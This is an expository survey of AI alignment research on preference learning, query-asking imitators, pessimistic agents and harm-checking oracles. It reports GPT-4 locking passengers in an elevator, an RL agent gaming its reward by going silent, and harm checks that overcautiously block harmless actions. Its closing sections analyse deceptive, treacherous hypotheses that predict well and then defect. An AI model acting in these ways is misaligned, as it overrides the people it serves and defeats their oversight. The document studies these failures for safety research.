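Here w_f is the weight of feature f, Φ_f(A) is the total amount of that feature in drive A, and β measures how reliably people choose. If two drives differ only a little in speed and the person still names speed, the weight of speed must be large, and that weight affects the car's behaviour on every road.

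Ten people answered 20 questions of each kind. In new traffic situations, they preferred the car that had learned from the feature questions 74% of the time. Each of those questions had two parts, so some of the improvement may come from having more answers. In a pilot study, people made more reliable comparisons when the system also asked about features. The system had picked drives that differed in only a few features, and such drives are probably easier to compare.

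People don't always know why they prefer something. In simulations, the system learned more when people could reply "I don't know" to the feature question. But when it also tried to predict these replies and choose its questions accordingly, it did much worse, which surprised Basu and colleagues.

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also learn from what people leave out. In their main task, people compare mushrooms with six features, including colour, smell and weight. If someone says they prefer one mushroom for its colour and shape, the system infers that the other four features made no difference. It can then swap the two mushrooms' weights or smells and assume the preference would stay the same. Each of the four features can be swapped or left alone, so one explained answer can become 16 comparisons.

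This helped most when only one of the six features mattered. In a study with 36 people, those who explained their choices in words did not take significantly longer than those who only compared mushrooms, and were no more frustrated. People who had to state a preference about each feature separately did take longer. With 12 people in each group, though, the study could have missed small differences.

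Leaving a feature out is weak evidence that it doesn't matter. Someone comparing two harmless mushrooms has no reason to mention poison. Peng and colleagues therefore swap only values that appeared in the pair, so this answer could never lead the system to treat a poisonous mushroom as equal to a harmless one. Assuming that unmentioned features never matter would save more questions, but in this example it could kill someone.

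### When the robot lacks the right feature

These methods start from a list of features, but Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues argue in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) that for most real tasks nobody can list all the relevant features in advance. Their robot can detect when a feature is missing. Suppose it carries a cup over a laptop and its owner pushes the arm aside. If none of the robot's features explains the push, it asks the owner to teach it a new one.

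An earlier paper by the same group, *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), introduced this teaching method. The owner guides the arm from directly above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, to a place where it is absent. The robot assumes only that the feature gets weaker along the way, because people are unreliable at putting exact numbers on a feature's strength. A path with 50 recorded positions still gives the robot 1,225 pairs in which it knows which position has more of the feature. Once the robot has learned the feature, it needs far less data to work out how much the owner cares about it.

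The results were less clear when novices taught the features in a simulator. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a simulated person gave the same method ten demonstrations for each missing feature, and the paper's own method still did better. The robot also discovers that a feature is missing only when somebody corrects it. That is soon enough for a cup above a laptop, but too late if nobody can see a problem until the damage is done.

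### Rules in ordinary language

The owner could also say "keep drinks away from electronics". This one sentence replaces separate corrections for the laptop, the phone and the keyboard, as long as the robot can tell what counts as electronics.

Developers of language models use written rules on a larger scale. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes several methods. One is rule-based rewards, in which developers write detailed rules that rank behaviour from acceptable to unacceptable, then reward the model during training according to how well its responses follow them. The rules replace people's ratings of individual responses.

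Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, starts with a list of principles. A model answers risky requests, criticizes each answer using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrites it. After training on the rewritten answers, the model produces pairs of responses, and a model judges which response fits a principle better. These judgments then guide further training in place of human judgments. If training used 100,000 pairs and 50 principles, each principle would replace 2,000 human judgments on average.

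A model specification is a long document that combines broad principles with specific rules, so the developer does not have to decide how to handle each kind of request separately.

### Judging the hypothesis instead of the case

People have to think of those rules themselves. In *imitative generalization*, a proposal Christiano developed with Beth Barnes at OpenAI, a system searches for a rule and people judge it. In their example, a system has to recognise dog breeds. Every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs stand on grass.

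The system looks for a description z that people find plausible and that would help them predict the known labels:

z* = argmax_z [ log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(y | x, z) ]

P_H(z) is the probability people assign to the description z before seeing the data. P_H(y | x, z) is the probability they would assign to label y for photograph x if they accepted the description. People estimate a sample of these probabilities, and models learn to predict the estimates they would give for the rest.

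The rules "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is any picture that is white at the bottom" predict the known labels equally well, so the choice between them depends on which is more plausible. In the tank parable, the learner initially gave more weight to brightness, but a person would surely have favoured tanks.

People then use the chosen description to label a random sample of the new photographs, and another model learns from their labels to predict how they would label the rest. Because the sample is drawn from the new photographs, this model doesn't have to generalize to an unfamiliar kind of picture. The people don't need to know any breeds beforehand.

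The hard part is finding descriptions that people can judge. A text that captured everything a neural network can learn about dogs might be far too long to read. A network with notes on what each part detects would be more compact, but a part labeled as a husky detector might really detect snow. Nobody has shown that this can work for a very capable system. A discussion preserved with *notes on learning the prior* considers letting a model act only on knowledge that people can interpret. That might be safer, but it would waste whatever else the model knows.

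### How many cases written rules leave open

A document can be correct in every sentence and still leave many cases open. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) describes this problem in protocol specifications, which define how devices exchange messages. A formal grammar permits a huge number of messages, while ordinary prose explains what the receiver should do with them. The prose does not cover some permitted messages, and for others it can be read in several incompatible ways. The paper attributes this to the way people write such documents, so more careful editing would not remove the problem entirely.

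In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for gaps in OpenAI's model specification. They had language models write more than 300,000 requests in which two values conflict. In one, a user about to meet a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most diverged on over 70,000.

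Companies may want their models to behave differently, so the five OpenAI models, which share a specification, are the better test. Three models judged whether the five models' answers followed that specification, including OpenAI's o3, which was also one of the five tested. All five failed on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they answered most alike. Disagreement is a good sign that a rule needs work, although all five can also break a rule when they agree.

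These figures use the judges' majority vote. If one judge's objection is enough, the 9.7% rises to 49.4%. Any two judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. In one dispute, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge objected that the curriculum broke the rule about factual accuracy, while another saw no problem because everything in it was true.

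Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to provoke conflicts, so these percentages don't show how often ordinary requests fall into a gap. A study by He and colleagues used real conversations with a chatbot. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic published in 2023 and asked five language models whether each response complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one of the five models dissented in more than half the conversations. The figure was over 85% for two of those rules, one about universal equality and one about desiring only humanity's benefit.

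One dissenter in five is a low threshold. Some of the disagreement probably also comes from conversations that have nothing to do with the rule, since it is unclear whether a recipe for soup fails to recognise universal equality. Still, a system that asked a person whenever its readings of a rule conflicted would ask very often. If it checked five rules that were each in dispute half the time, and the disputes were independent, at least one would be in dispute for 97% of responses. (Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may agree more.)

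Many of these questions would be unnecessary. *Position* (2026) distinguishes gaps where the speaker has an unstated preference from gaps where any reading will do, as in "use any reasonable color scheme". Only the first kind can be worth a question. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges found every answer compliant, but OpenAI presumably prefers the helpful refusals, so a question would have been useful here.

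### When a rule is worth writing in advance

In 1992, the legal economist Louis Kaplow analysed a similar choice between legal rules and standards. A rule such as a speed limit settles in advance what the law requires, while a standard such as "drive safely" leaves this to whoever judges the case. Rules take more work to write than standards but less work to apply each time. Kaplow concluded that rules are better when similar cases arise often, and standards are better when cases are rare or varied.

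Mistakes can be added to this calculation. Suppose a rule takes F minutes to write and saves s minutes of questions per case, but gives the wrong answer in a fraction e of cases, each with a loss worth L minutes. Over N cases, the rule is worth writing if

N(s − eL) > F

A rule that takes 40 hours to write and saves four minutes per case recovers that time after 600 cases if it never goes wrong. If it goes wrong in 1% of cases and each mistake is as bad as ten lost hours, the average loss is six minutes per case, which is more than the four minutes saved, so the rule does more harm than good however often people use it.

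Rules suit a chatbot that answers millions of similar requests, but they are a poor fit for an agent that keeps doing new things, because many of its cases will arise only once. The agent can also start by asking about single cases, see which ones recur, and propose a rule when several answers support it.

### Mistakes that spread

A rule can be clear and still lead to bad decisions in cases its author didn't imagine. Someone who says "wind never matters" while a robot is tidying the kitchen may not want the robot to apply that rule when flying a drone. He and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 controlled an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. After earlier passengers had mentioned a deadly virus and a lockdown, a couple asked to go to the lobby, and GPT-4 locked them in the elevator for their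 own safety.

A wrong answer about a rule also does more damage than a wrong answer about one entry in a table. Suppose three of the 20 conditions matter, and the person mistakenly says that one of them doesn't. The learner will then approve every plan that meets the other two, including 131,072 that it should reject. If each of the 20 answers has a 95% chance of being right, there is only a 36% chance that all of them are.

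Testing each answer on a sample case reduces this risk. After a person says that a condition doesn't matter, the learner can describe a plan that fails only that condition and ask whether the person would approve it. If the two answers conflict, the person has misunderstood a question or the rule has an exception, and the learner asks again. If answers are 95% reliable and errors are independent, there is about a 95% chance that every mistake shows up as a conflict. The learner needs 40 questions and about two follow-ups, which is few for a million hypotheses. But people who misunderstand a condition may well make the same mistake twice.

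He and colleagues automated a related test for written rules. One model proposed new wordings, and another judged sample conversations under 12 styles of legal interpretation. The program favoured wordings on which the 12 readings agreed. Rewording the rule that a response must "minimize overall threats to humanity" reduced the measure of disagreement on 5,000 other conversations from 0.413 to 0.033. Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning.

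He and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't guarantee that a rule still expresses what its author wanted. One of their original rules required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the revision only forbids promoting or condoning it. A soup recipe clearly satisfies the revised rule, which may explain why the readings agree more. But an answer that describes torture without objecting to it also satisfies the revised rule. A person therefore has to check the verdicts on sample cases as well as how often the readings agree.

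It also matters which plans people review. If a rule is wrong about one plan in eight, 20 random plans have a 93% chance of including one that exposes the error. If it is wrong about one in 1,000, the chance is 2%, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 plans. An agent that searches for high-scoring plans may still find the exceptions quickly, so the most useful plans to show people are the ones it would choose under the proposed rule. The agent can look for these plans before anyone adopts the rule, and again whenever it gains new abilities.

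## Ignoring implausible hypotheses: the algorithm and its query bounds

Even a well-tested rule has countless rivals that agree with it on every case people have checked. In the earlier example with tables of 20-bit inputs, a learner ignored such rivals by asking only when the minority answer held at least 1% of its posterior weight. With a threshold like this, we can calculate the largest number of questions the learner could ask and the conditions under which it makes no mistakes.

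### A limit on the number of questions

Suppose every hypothesis answers yes or no to each input, the person's replies are always correct, and the intended hypothesis has a starting weight of w. For each new input, the learner adds up the posterior weight of the hypotheses that answer "yes" and of those that answer "no". If the smaller total is at least a threshold a, the learner asks the person, then discards every hypothesis that the reply contradicts. Otherwise it gives the answer with more weight.

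Each question removes at least a share a of the remaining weight, because both answers had at least that much behind them. If the starting weights add up to 1, at most (1 − a)^m remains after m questions. The intended hypothesis always survives, so at least w must remain. Therefore (1 − a)^m ≥ w, which gives

m ≤ ln(1/w) / −ln(1 − a)

If a is no higher than w, the learner also makes no mistakes. The posterior weight of the intended hypothesis never falls below w, because only other hypotheses are eliminated. So whenever the intended hypothesis is in the minority, the minority has a total weight of at least w, and the learner asks.

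When a equals w, the limit is about 460 questions for w = 1% and about 14 million for w = 1/2^20. The second figure is larger than the number of possible 20-bit inputs, so the limit has no effect for inputs of that length.

The learner can do better by raising its threshold as it eliminates hypotheses. Once it has eliminated half the starting weight, the intended hypothesis must have a posterior weight of at least 2w, so the learner can safely ignore smaller minorities. In general, it can count every surviving hypothesis at its starting weight and ask only if the minority's total is at least w. Each answer eliminates at least w, and at least w must remain at the end, so the learner asks at most 1/w − 1 questions. That is 99 in the first case and 1,048,575 in the second, which is also the KWIK limit for 2^20 equally likely hypotheses.

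A learner reaches these limits only if each question removes very little weight. If every disputed input split the remaining weight in half, it would ask at most six questions in the first case and 20 in the second. The limits also don't depend on the number of hypotheses, so even an infinite list is manageable if the intended hypothesis starts with enough weight. (Researchers disagree about how small w may be for a capable agent.)

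### Setting the threshold

A higher threshold reduces the number of questions. If w is 1% and a is 10%, the first formula allows at most 43 questions. But suppose only two hypotheses are left, the intended one with 1% of the weight and a rival with 99%. The learner then follows the rival on every disputed input without asking, and since it sees the right answer only when it asks, it never finds out that it is wrong. Replies about other inputs may prevent this by lifting the intended hypothesis above 10% before it matters.

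Designers don't know w, so they can't simply set a equal to it. Taylor's "grain of truth" assumption, from the talk published by MIRI, suggests another way to choose. If Q stands for the learner's starting weights and P for the unknown right ones, it requires that, for every hypothesis f,

Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k

If k is 1,000, a hypothesis that deserves a probability of 10% must get at least 0.01%. Taylor wanted a learner that would do almost as well as one that knew P. Early results suggested that a learner could do this in some settings without behaving catastrophically, but the work was unfinished.

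For the threshold rule, the assumption limits the risk of ignoring the intended hypothesis. Suppose k is 1,000 and 0.001% of the total starting weight is on hypotheses whose individual weights are below a. Under the right weights, those hypotheses hold at most 1% of the total, so there is at most a 1% chance that the intended hypothesis is among them. Someone has to guess k to calculate this limit. The limit is useful when a few hypotheses hold nearly all the weight. If the weight is spread evenly over every possible table, all the hypotheses fall below any practical threshold, and the assumption offers no protection.

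### An imitator that asks

The simple rule assumes that people always give the same correct answer, but a person may act differently in the same situation on different days. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) allows for this. Its system learns to imitate a mentor, and each hypothesis is a policy that gives every action a probability. These probabilities can depend on everything that has happened so far. The only assumption is that the mentor's policy is on a known list, which may be infinite.

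The imitator ranks the policies by posterior weight. The policy in place n belongs to the plausible set if

w(π_n) ≥ α · [ w(π_1) + … + w(π_n) ]

Suppose four policies have weights of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and α is 0.05. The third policy has 9% out of a running total of 99%, which is above α, so the imitator keeps it. The fourth has 1% out of 100%, which is below α, so the imitator ignores it.

For each action, the imitator then finds the lowest probability that any plausible policy gives it. It takes each action with that lowest probability and asks the mentor with the remaining probability. If one policy turns left 90% of the time and another 60% of the time, and both otherwise turn right, the imitator turns left with probability 60%, turns right with probability 10%, and asks with probability 30%. If both policies turned left half the time, the imitator would choose a direction at random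 and never ask, because the policies agree even though the mentor's next move is unpredictable.

As long as the mentor's policy is in the plausible set, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the mentor would be, so it never does anything the mentor would never do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the mentor's policy stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is 0.01, setting α to 0.0001 makes this probability at least 99%.

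They also limit the questions. Let θ_t be the chance of asking at step t, and |A| the number of possible actions. Then

E[ Σ θ_t³ ] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

The chance of asking must therefore approach zero, but the imitator might never stop asking. For example, if the chance at step t were 1/√t, the sum of its cubes would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first hundred million.

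With two actions, w at 1% and α at 0.0001, the limit is 4.8 × 10^15. An imitator that took one step a second and asked at every step could run for 150 million years without exceeding it. Because α has to be smaller than w, the limit grows as 1/w⁴, so making w ten times smaller makes the limit 10,000 times larger. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call this dependence disappointing and don't know whether a better proof could improve it.

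In their toy example, the imitator asked far fewer questions than the theorem's upper bound. An employee of a travel agency recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million models of the employee. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of 487 questions per run, and no client left. About 12,300 steps per run involved a recommendation, so it asked about roughly 4% of them. If all the models started with equal weight, the theorem's bound would be more than 10^50 questions. The case was easy, though, because the true model was on the list and its 12 unknown numbers could each take only three values.

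Starting with a series of demonstrations can also help, by raising w before the imitator acts alone. If each demonstration ruled out half the remaining weight, 20 of them would raise w from one in 2^20 to nearly 1. But if each rival policy differed from the mentor's at only one step, and that step was different for every rival, the demonstrations would rule out rivals one at a time.

### Why the imitator doesn't average

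An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages its hypotheses' predictions and never needs to ask. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows what can go wrong when another system optimizes against that average. Developers often train a language model for reward while limiting its KL divergence from a model that imitates people. In an unfamiliar situation, an averaging imitator can't rule out simple behaviour that no person it learned from would show, so it gives that behaviour some probability. The model trained for reward can then adopt that behaviour with only a small increase in KL divergence.

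In the experiment, the trained agent played a teacher and earned reward when a student's replies sounded positive. The imitator was Mixtral, an openly available language model. An empty reply from the student scored 0.5, and the agent learned to say nothing. It did so more consistently with a KL budget of 20 than with 10, but even a budget of 10 lets the agent adopt behaviour to which the imitator assigns a probability of about one in 22,000. Real teachers probably stay silent much less often than that.

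Using the asking imitator instead would avoid the problem in theory. Its probabilities never exceed the mentor's, so an agent within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the mentor. But nobody knows a practical way to compute this imitator for a large model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues think an ensemble of models might help approximate the plausible set, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every important hypothesis. That would probably be hard to show, since the retrained networks described earlier shared many of their mistakes.

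### A pessimistic agent

The imitator only tries to match its mentor. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can outperform its mentor. The agent's hypotheses are models of the world that predict observations and rewards, with rewards between 0 and 1. It adds models to its plausible set, starting with the most probable, until their combined posterior weight exceeds β. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the set.

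A purely pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new, so this agent sometimes hands control to a mentor. At each step, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior, and calculates the reward X that the modelled mentor would earn in the modelled world. It defers to the real mentor if X exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward Y by more than a random amount Z. If X is 0.8, Y is 0.6 and Z is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, the agent defers 10% of the time. It also defers whenever Y is zero.

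Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would and the chance of deferring goes to zero. They give no limit on how many questions this takes.

The safety result relies on a false hypothesis that the evidence can't eliminate. Suppose the agent has never caused a fire. One model matches the true one until the agent first causes a fire, then predicts zero reward forever. Until then, the two models predict the same data, so the ratio of their weights, c, stays constant. If the false model is in the plausible set, any action that causes a fire has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent therefore does something else, or defers to the mentor if every policy has a worst case of zero.

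The designers don't need to describe the fire or even think of it, as long as the agent's models are complex enough to detect it. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause the event is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c·w)

where w is the starting weight of the true model. If w is 1% and c is one in 1,000, a 99% guarantee requires the agent to leave out less than one ten-millionth of its posterior weight. So protection against unforeseen events requires the agent to consider hypotheses that a threshold of 1% would discard.

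### Weighing plausibility against harm

Those thresholds also don't depend on the stakes. If a hypothesis has a one-in-a-million chance of being right and predicts a loss of a billion units, its expected loss is 1,000 units, but a learner with a 1% threshold would not ask about it.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a check that weighs plausibility against danger. Before the agent takes an action in situation x, the check looks for the theory τ with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted chance of harm:

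τ̃ = argmax over τ of P(τ | D) · P(harm | τ, x)

D is the data so far. The check blocks the action if this theory's own prediction of harm is above a fixed limit.

Suppose one theory has 95% of the weight and predicts a 2% chance of harm, while another has 5% and predicts 80%. Multiplying each theory's weight by its predicted chance of harm gives 1.9% and 4%, so the check uses the second theory. That theory's 80% prediction exceeds a limit of 10%, so the check blocks the action. A check that took the weighted average of the two predictions would estimate 5.9% and allow the action.

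With enough independent data from a fixed source, the true chance of harm is no higher than the chosen theory predicts, but the proof doesn't establish how much data is enough. An agent that learns from the results of its own actions doesn't get such data, and for this case Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove a weaker result. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm is always at most the largest product divided by δw. If δ and w are both 1%, showing that the chance of harm is below 10% requires every product to be below one in 100,000. A theory with a weight of only one in 100,000 can therefore block an action if it predicts that harm is certain.

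The rule treats harm as something that either happens or doesn't, so it doesn't distinguish a broken vase from a disaster. But the proof also works with expected losses. The one-in-a-million hypothesis has a product of 1,000, and dividing that by δw gives an upper bound of 10 million on the true expected loss. The rule can therefore account for the stakes, but the agent then has many more reasons to ask.

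A second check in the paper uses the same kind of plausible set as the imitator does. If α is below δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest prediction in the set. This limit is usually much tighter, but the set is harder to compute.

Both checks showed the trade-off in a simulated game. An agent repeatedly chose from ten options while learning about their rewards, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. The second check blocked few actions when α was near 1, and the agent often caused an explosion. When α was near 0, it blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. At values of α in between, it did about as well as a check that averaged over all the theories. The first check was about as cautious as the second was at a low α. The agent had nobody to ask, but if it had asked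 a question each time a check blocked an action, it would have asked about nearly every choice under the most cautious checks.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem. Some simple theory that fits the data may still predict harm from a harmless action, however much data the system has. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help.

Later work by Bengio's group relies more on averaging over theories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that keeps a posterior over competing theories and favours simple ones that fit the data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a check that withholds an answer if giving it, rather than saying nothing, raises the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. For example, going from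 a 1% to a 2% chance of harm raises the log-odds by about 0.7. Because the prediction averages over theories, a theory with a posterior probability of one in a million can add at most one in a million to the predicted chance of harm. The paper's safety theorem also uses the posterior to measure danger, so it doesn't cover a hazard whose posterior probability is wrongly low.

### Golden handcuffs

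Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, build the size of the loss into the agent. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could be as low as −L, where L is large. It maximizes its average expected reward, and defers to a mentor whenever the best value it can expect is −1 or below. Since no reward exceeds 1, if the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L forever, this value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. The agent therefore defers once p reaches 2/(L + 1). If L is a million, a chance of two in a million is enough to make it defer.

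They prove that the expected number of these deferrals is at most

L / (1 − γ) · ln(1/w)

where γ is again the discount on later steps. With L at 1,000, γ at 0.99 and w at 1%, that is about 460,000. If w falls to one in 2^20, the limit only triples, to 1.4 million, whereas the imitator's limit grows as 1/w⁴.

The difficulty is now setting L high enough. To guarantee that the agent won't be the first to cause some event, L has to be at least 2^(K+C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that detects the event and C is an unknown constant. Each extra bit in K doubles the required L and the limit on deferrals, so ten more bits multiply both by 1,024. Unlike the guarantee for the 2020 agent, this one doesn't depend on w.

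The agent also follows the mentor at random times, to learn strategies it would not have tried. With the paper's settings and γ at 0.99, after a million steps, the agent has a 1% chance at each step it controls of handing over to the mentor for about 230 steps, so the mentor is in control about 70% of the time. After a billion steps, the mentor is still in control about a quarter of the time. This share eventually approaches zero, but a human mentor would have to choose most of the actions for a very long time. A trusted AI policy could act as the mentor instead, if one existed.

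Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent treats good and bad surprises alike, so it may be unable to achieve anything that its mentors can't. No computer can run the exact agent, because it considers every possible program.

*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) examines what happens when a learned predictor replaces the ideal one. A more cautious threshold can ensure that the agent defers whenever the ideal agent would. If the estimated value could be wrong by 0.5, for example, the agent can defer at −0.5 instead of −1, though it will then ask some unnecessary questions. But the possible error is largest in situations that were rare in training. If a situation had a one-in-10,000 chance of arising in training, the limit on the predictor's error there is 10,000 times looser than the overall limit. Planning tends to favor situations where the predictor overestimates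 value, so the agent may need the widest safety margin, and the most questions, in the situations its planning favors most.

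## Whether a capable agent gives the intended hypothesis enough weight

Most of these limits on the number of questions depend on w, the starting weight of the intended hypothesis. In the examples w was 1% or one in 2^20, but an agent that considers every program it could run would give the intended one far less weight. In 2021 Michael Cohen presented the asking imitator in a LessWrong post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. In the comments, Cohen and Paul Christiano argued about how small this weight would be and how much that matters.

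### Hypotheses that contain an agent

The *inner alignment problem* is that a learner selects hypotheses because they predict well, but a program that predicts well may have its own goal. The program could predict the mentor perfectly for years, so that the learner gives it more weight, and then make one false prediction when the learner's acting on it would serve that goal. The commenters called such hypotheses treacherous. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gave the example of a program that simulates an alien civilization whose members realize they are in a simulation and predict well to be selected.

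Cohen claimed that asking limits the effect a treacherous hypothesis can have. Its false prediction conflicts with the mentor's true policy, so if that policy is still in the plausible set, the imitator asks instead of acting. The paper's main result is an upper bound on the probability of an event when the imitator acts, for events that would have been unlikely if the mentor had acted the whole time. Cohen offered this as a starting point and didn't claim that removing such hypotheses from real systems would be easy.

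Christiano asked how many questions this would take, and described a hard case in which a learner has 1,000 equally likely hypotheses and faces 1,000 decisions. At each decision, exactly one hypothesis disagrees with the rest. That hypothesis is wrong at 999 of the decisions, but at the remaining one it is the intended hypothesis, and following the majority would be catastrophic. The learner can't tell which decision that is, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions grows as 1/w, where w is the weight the learner gives the intended hypothesis. Christiano thought w was probably below 2^(−10^14) for a complete model of a person.

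### Two phases of learning

Cohen accepted the hard case and said that the bound in the paper was even worse. But Cohen thought the case was a preposterous picture of how learning would go, because most hypotheses are wrong about nearly everything at first. If the agent's first observation were a paragraph of text, at least half of the hypotheses with more weight than the intended one would have predicted different words. As long as each new observation contradicts at least half of those that remain, the number of observations needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/w.

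If w is 2^(−10^14), that logarithm is still so large that halving the rival hypotheses once a second would take about three million years. But a page of recorded behaviour can rule out far more than half of them, without anyone having to answer a question.

The second phase begins when only hypotheses that predict well are left. Each treacherous hypothesis errs once, at a moment that suits its goal. A single reply eliminates 1,000 of them if they all err at the same step, but it takes 1,000 replies if each errs at a different step. The important quantity in this phase is how much weight the treacherous hypotheses have compared with the intended one.

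Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, sketched an algorithm in which both phases are visible. Let δ be a known lower limit on the starting weight of the intended hypothesis, and ε an upper limit on the total starting weight of all treacherous ones. The learner discards every hypothesis that starts below δ. For each yes/no decision, it adds up the starting weights of the surviving hypotheses on each side. If one side leads by more than ε, or has no opposition, the learner follows it. Otherwise it asks. The number of questions is roughly

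log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ

While the surviving weight is much greater than ε, the learner asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each reply removes about half. Once the surviving weight falls to around ε, a reply may remove only one hypothesis of weight δ. With ε at 1% and δ at one in a million, the first phase takes about seven questions and the second up to about 10,000. Under the earlier rule, the learner asked whenever the minority could include the intended hypothesis, which might have taken a million questions.

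Kosoy's learner asks fewer questions by accepting some mistakes. When one side leads by more than ε, the treacherous hypotheses can't have decided the result, but the intended hypothesis may still be on the losing side. Kosoy assumed that a prediction is safe if the honest hypotheses alone would have produced it. That assumption is doubtful for an agent learning what people want. For example, the brightness hypothesis in the tank parable has no goal of its own, but it still fails to recognise a tank under cloud.

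Christiano agreed that the sketch settled the number of questions for people who always answer the same way. For people whose answers vary, he expected the second term to become (ε/δ)², which is 100 million in this example, because a treacherous hypothesis could then shift the probabilities slightly instead of making one clear error. He also asked whether it is always safe to wait for an answer, since many aligned systems might all stop and wait at once.

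### How large the ratio might be

Christiano gave a significant probability to ε/δ being 2^100 or more. Under a prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit, an effective treacherous model gets 2^100 times as much weight as the intended one if it is just 100 bits shorter. For models a trillion bits long, that is a difference of one part in ten billion. A person answering one question a second would need more than a trillion times the age of the universe to answer 2^100 questions.

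Cohen replied that the intended model is probably shorter than a treacherous one, which has to compute both what the mentor would do and when to depart from it. Removing the second computation would leave a shorter program that predicts honestly. Christiano answered that part of a program can be longer than the whole when written out separately. For example, a short program could generate a detailed model of a person and then run it, and that model would be longer than the program. Christiano added that if the honest model could always be shortened in the same way, designers could pick the shortest model and would have no inner alignment problem left to solve.

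Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", gave a different reason to expect a large ratio. Compare two agents that plan in the same way but have different goals. Their planning machinery takes the same number of bits, so the difference in length comes only from the goals:

K(M_aligned) − K(M_deceptive) ≈ K(U_aligned) − K(U_deceptive)

K is the length of the shortest description, M is a model and U is its goal. Almost any goal can give a deceptive agent a reason to behave well during training, so its goal can be very simple, while the aligned agent's goal has to include everything people care about. If the aligned goal took 150 bits to describe and the deceptive one 50, the ratio would again be 2^100. But the gap might be much smaller for an agent that already has a detailed model of people, because it might need few extra bits to specify "what these people want".

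Cohen also argued that a high ratio might not lead to so many questions, because stopping one treacherous hypothesis with n times the weight of the intended one takes a single question, not n. Christiano replied that a model 100 bits shorter than the intended one can be padded with useless bits in about 2^100 ways, and each version could err at a different time. Cohen wasn't convinced that the padding would take up no extra length.

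Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about when treacherous hypotheses would err. Some moments offer far more influence than others, so Cohen expected many of these hypotheses to choose the same ones. Spreading out their errors would use up the questions people are willing to answer and so help later attempts, but a hypothesis that errs early for this purpose gains nothing for its own goal. Christiano argued that if there were two billion treacherous hypotheses and people would answer only a billion questions, some of the two billion best opportunities must have at most a one-half chance of prompting a question, and a competent hypothesis would choose one of those. Cohen answered that the imitator doesn't decide in advance when to ask, because disagreement between the hypotheses triggers the question.

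Cohen is right about the imitator as defined, which can ask any number of questions. But if people stop answering after the first billion questions, someone has to raise the threshold, and then Christiano's argument applies. Cohen preferred to count the share of steps with a question instead of the total number of questions, so an attempt that is delayed long enough would count as a success.

A better prior might reduce the ratio. A hypothesis about the whole world also has to specify where in that world the learner's data come from. A treacherous hypothesis can do this in fewer bits, because the agents inside it would choose to simulate only the moments when the learner's decision matters. Kosoy proposed a prior with a large fixed allowance for this part of the description, so that shortening it would give a hypothesis no advantage. Christiano found the approach frightening, since any detail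 the designers got wrong might leave a gap to exploit. He wanted a learner that could notice anything the agents inside its hypotheses could notice, which would require it to be very capable.

### Why more data does not remove the rivals

Cohen's 2024 paper with Hutter, Bengio and Russell describes how to build rival hypotheses that past data cannot refute. The method works with any model of the mentor and any event that has never happened. The rival copies the model until the event occurs, then switches to whatever earns the most reward. Cohen and colleagues show that the rival's program is longer than the model's only by the bits needed to describe the event, the reward and the level of reward to aim for, plus a small constant. The two make identical predictions until the event happens, so the ratio of their weights stays the same until then.

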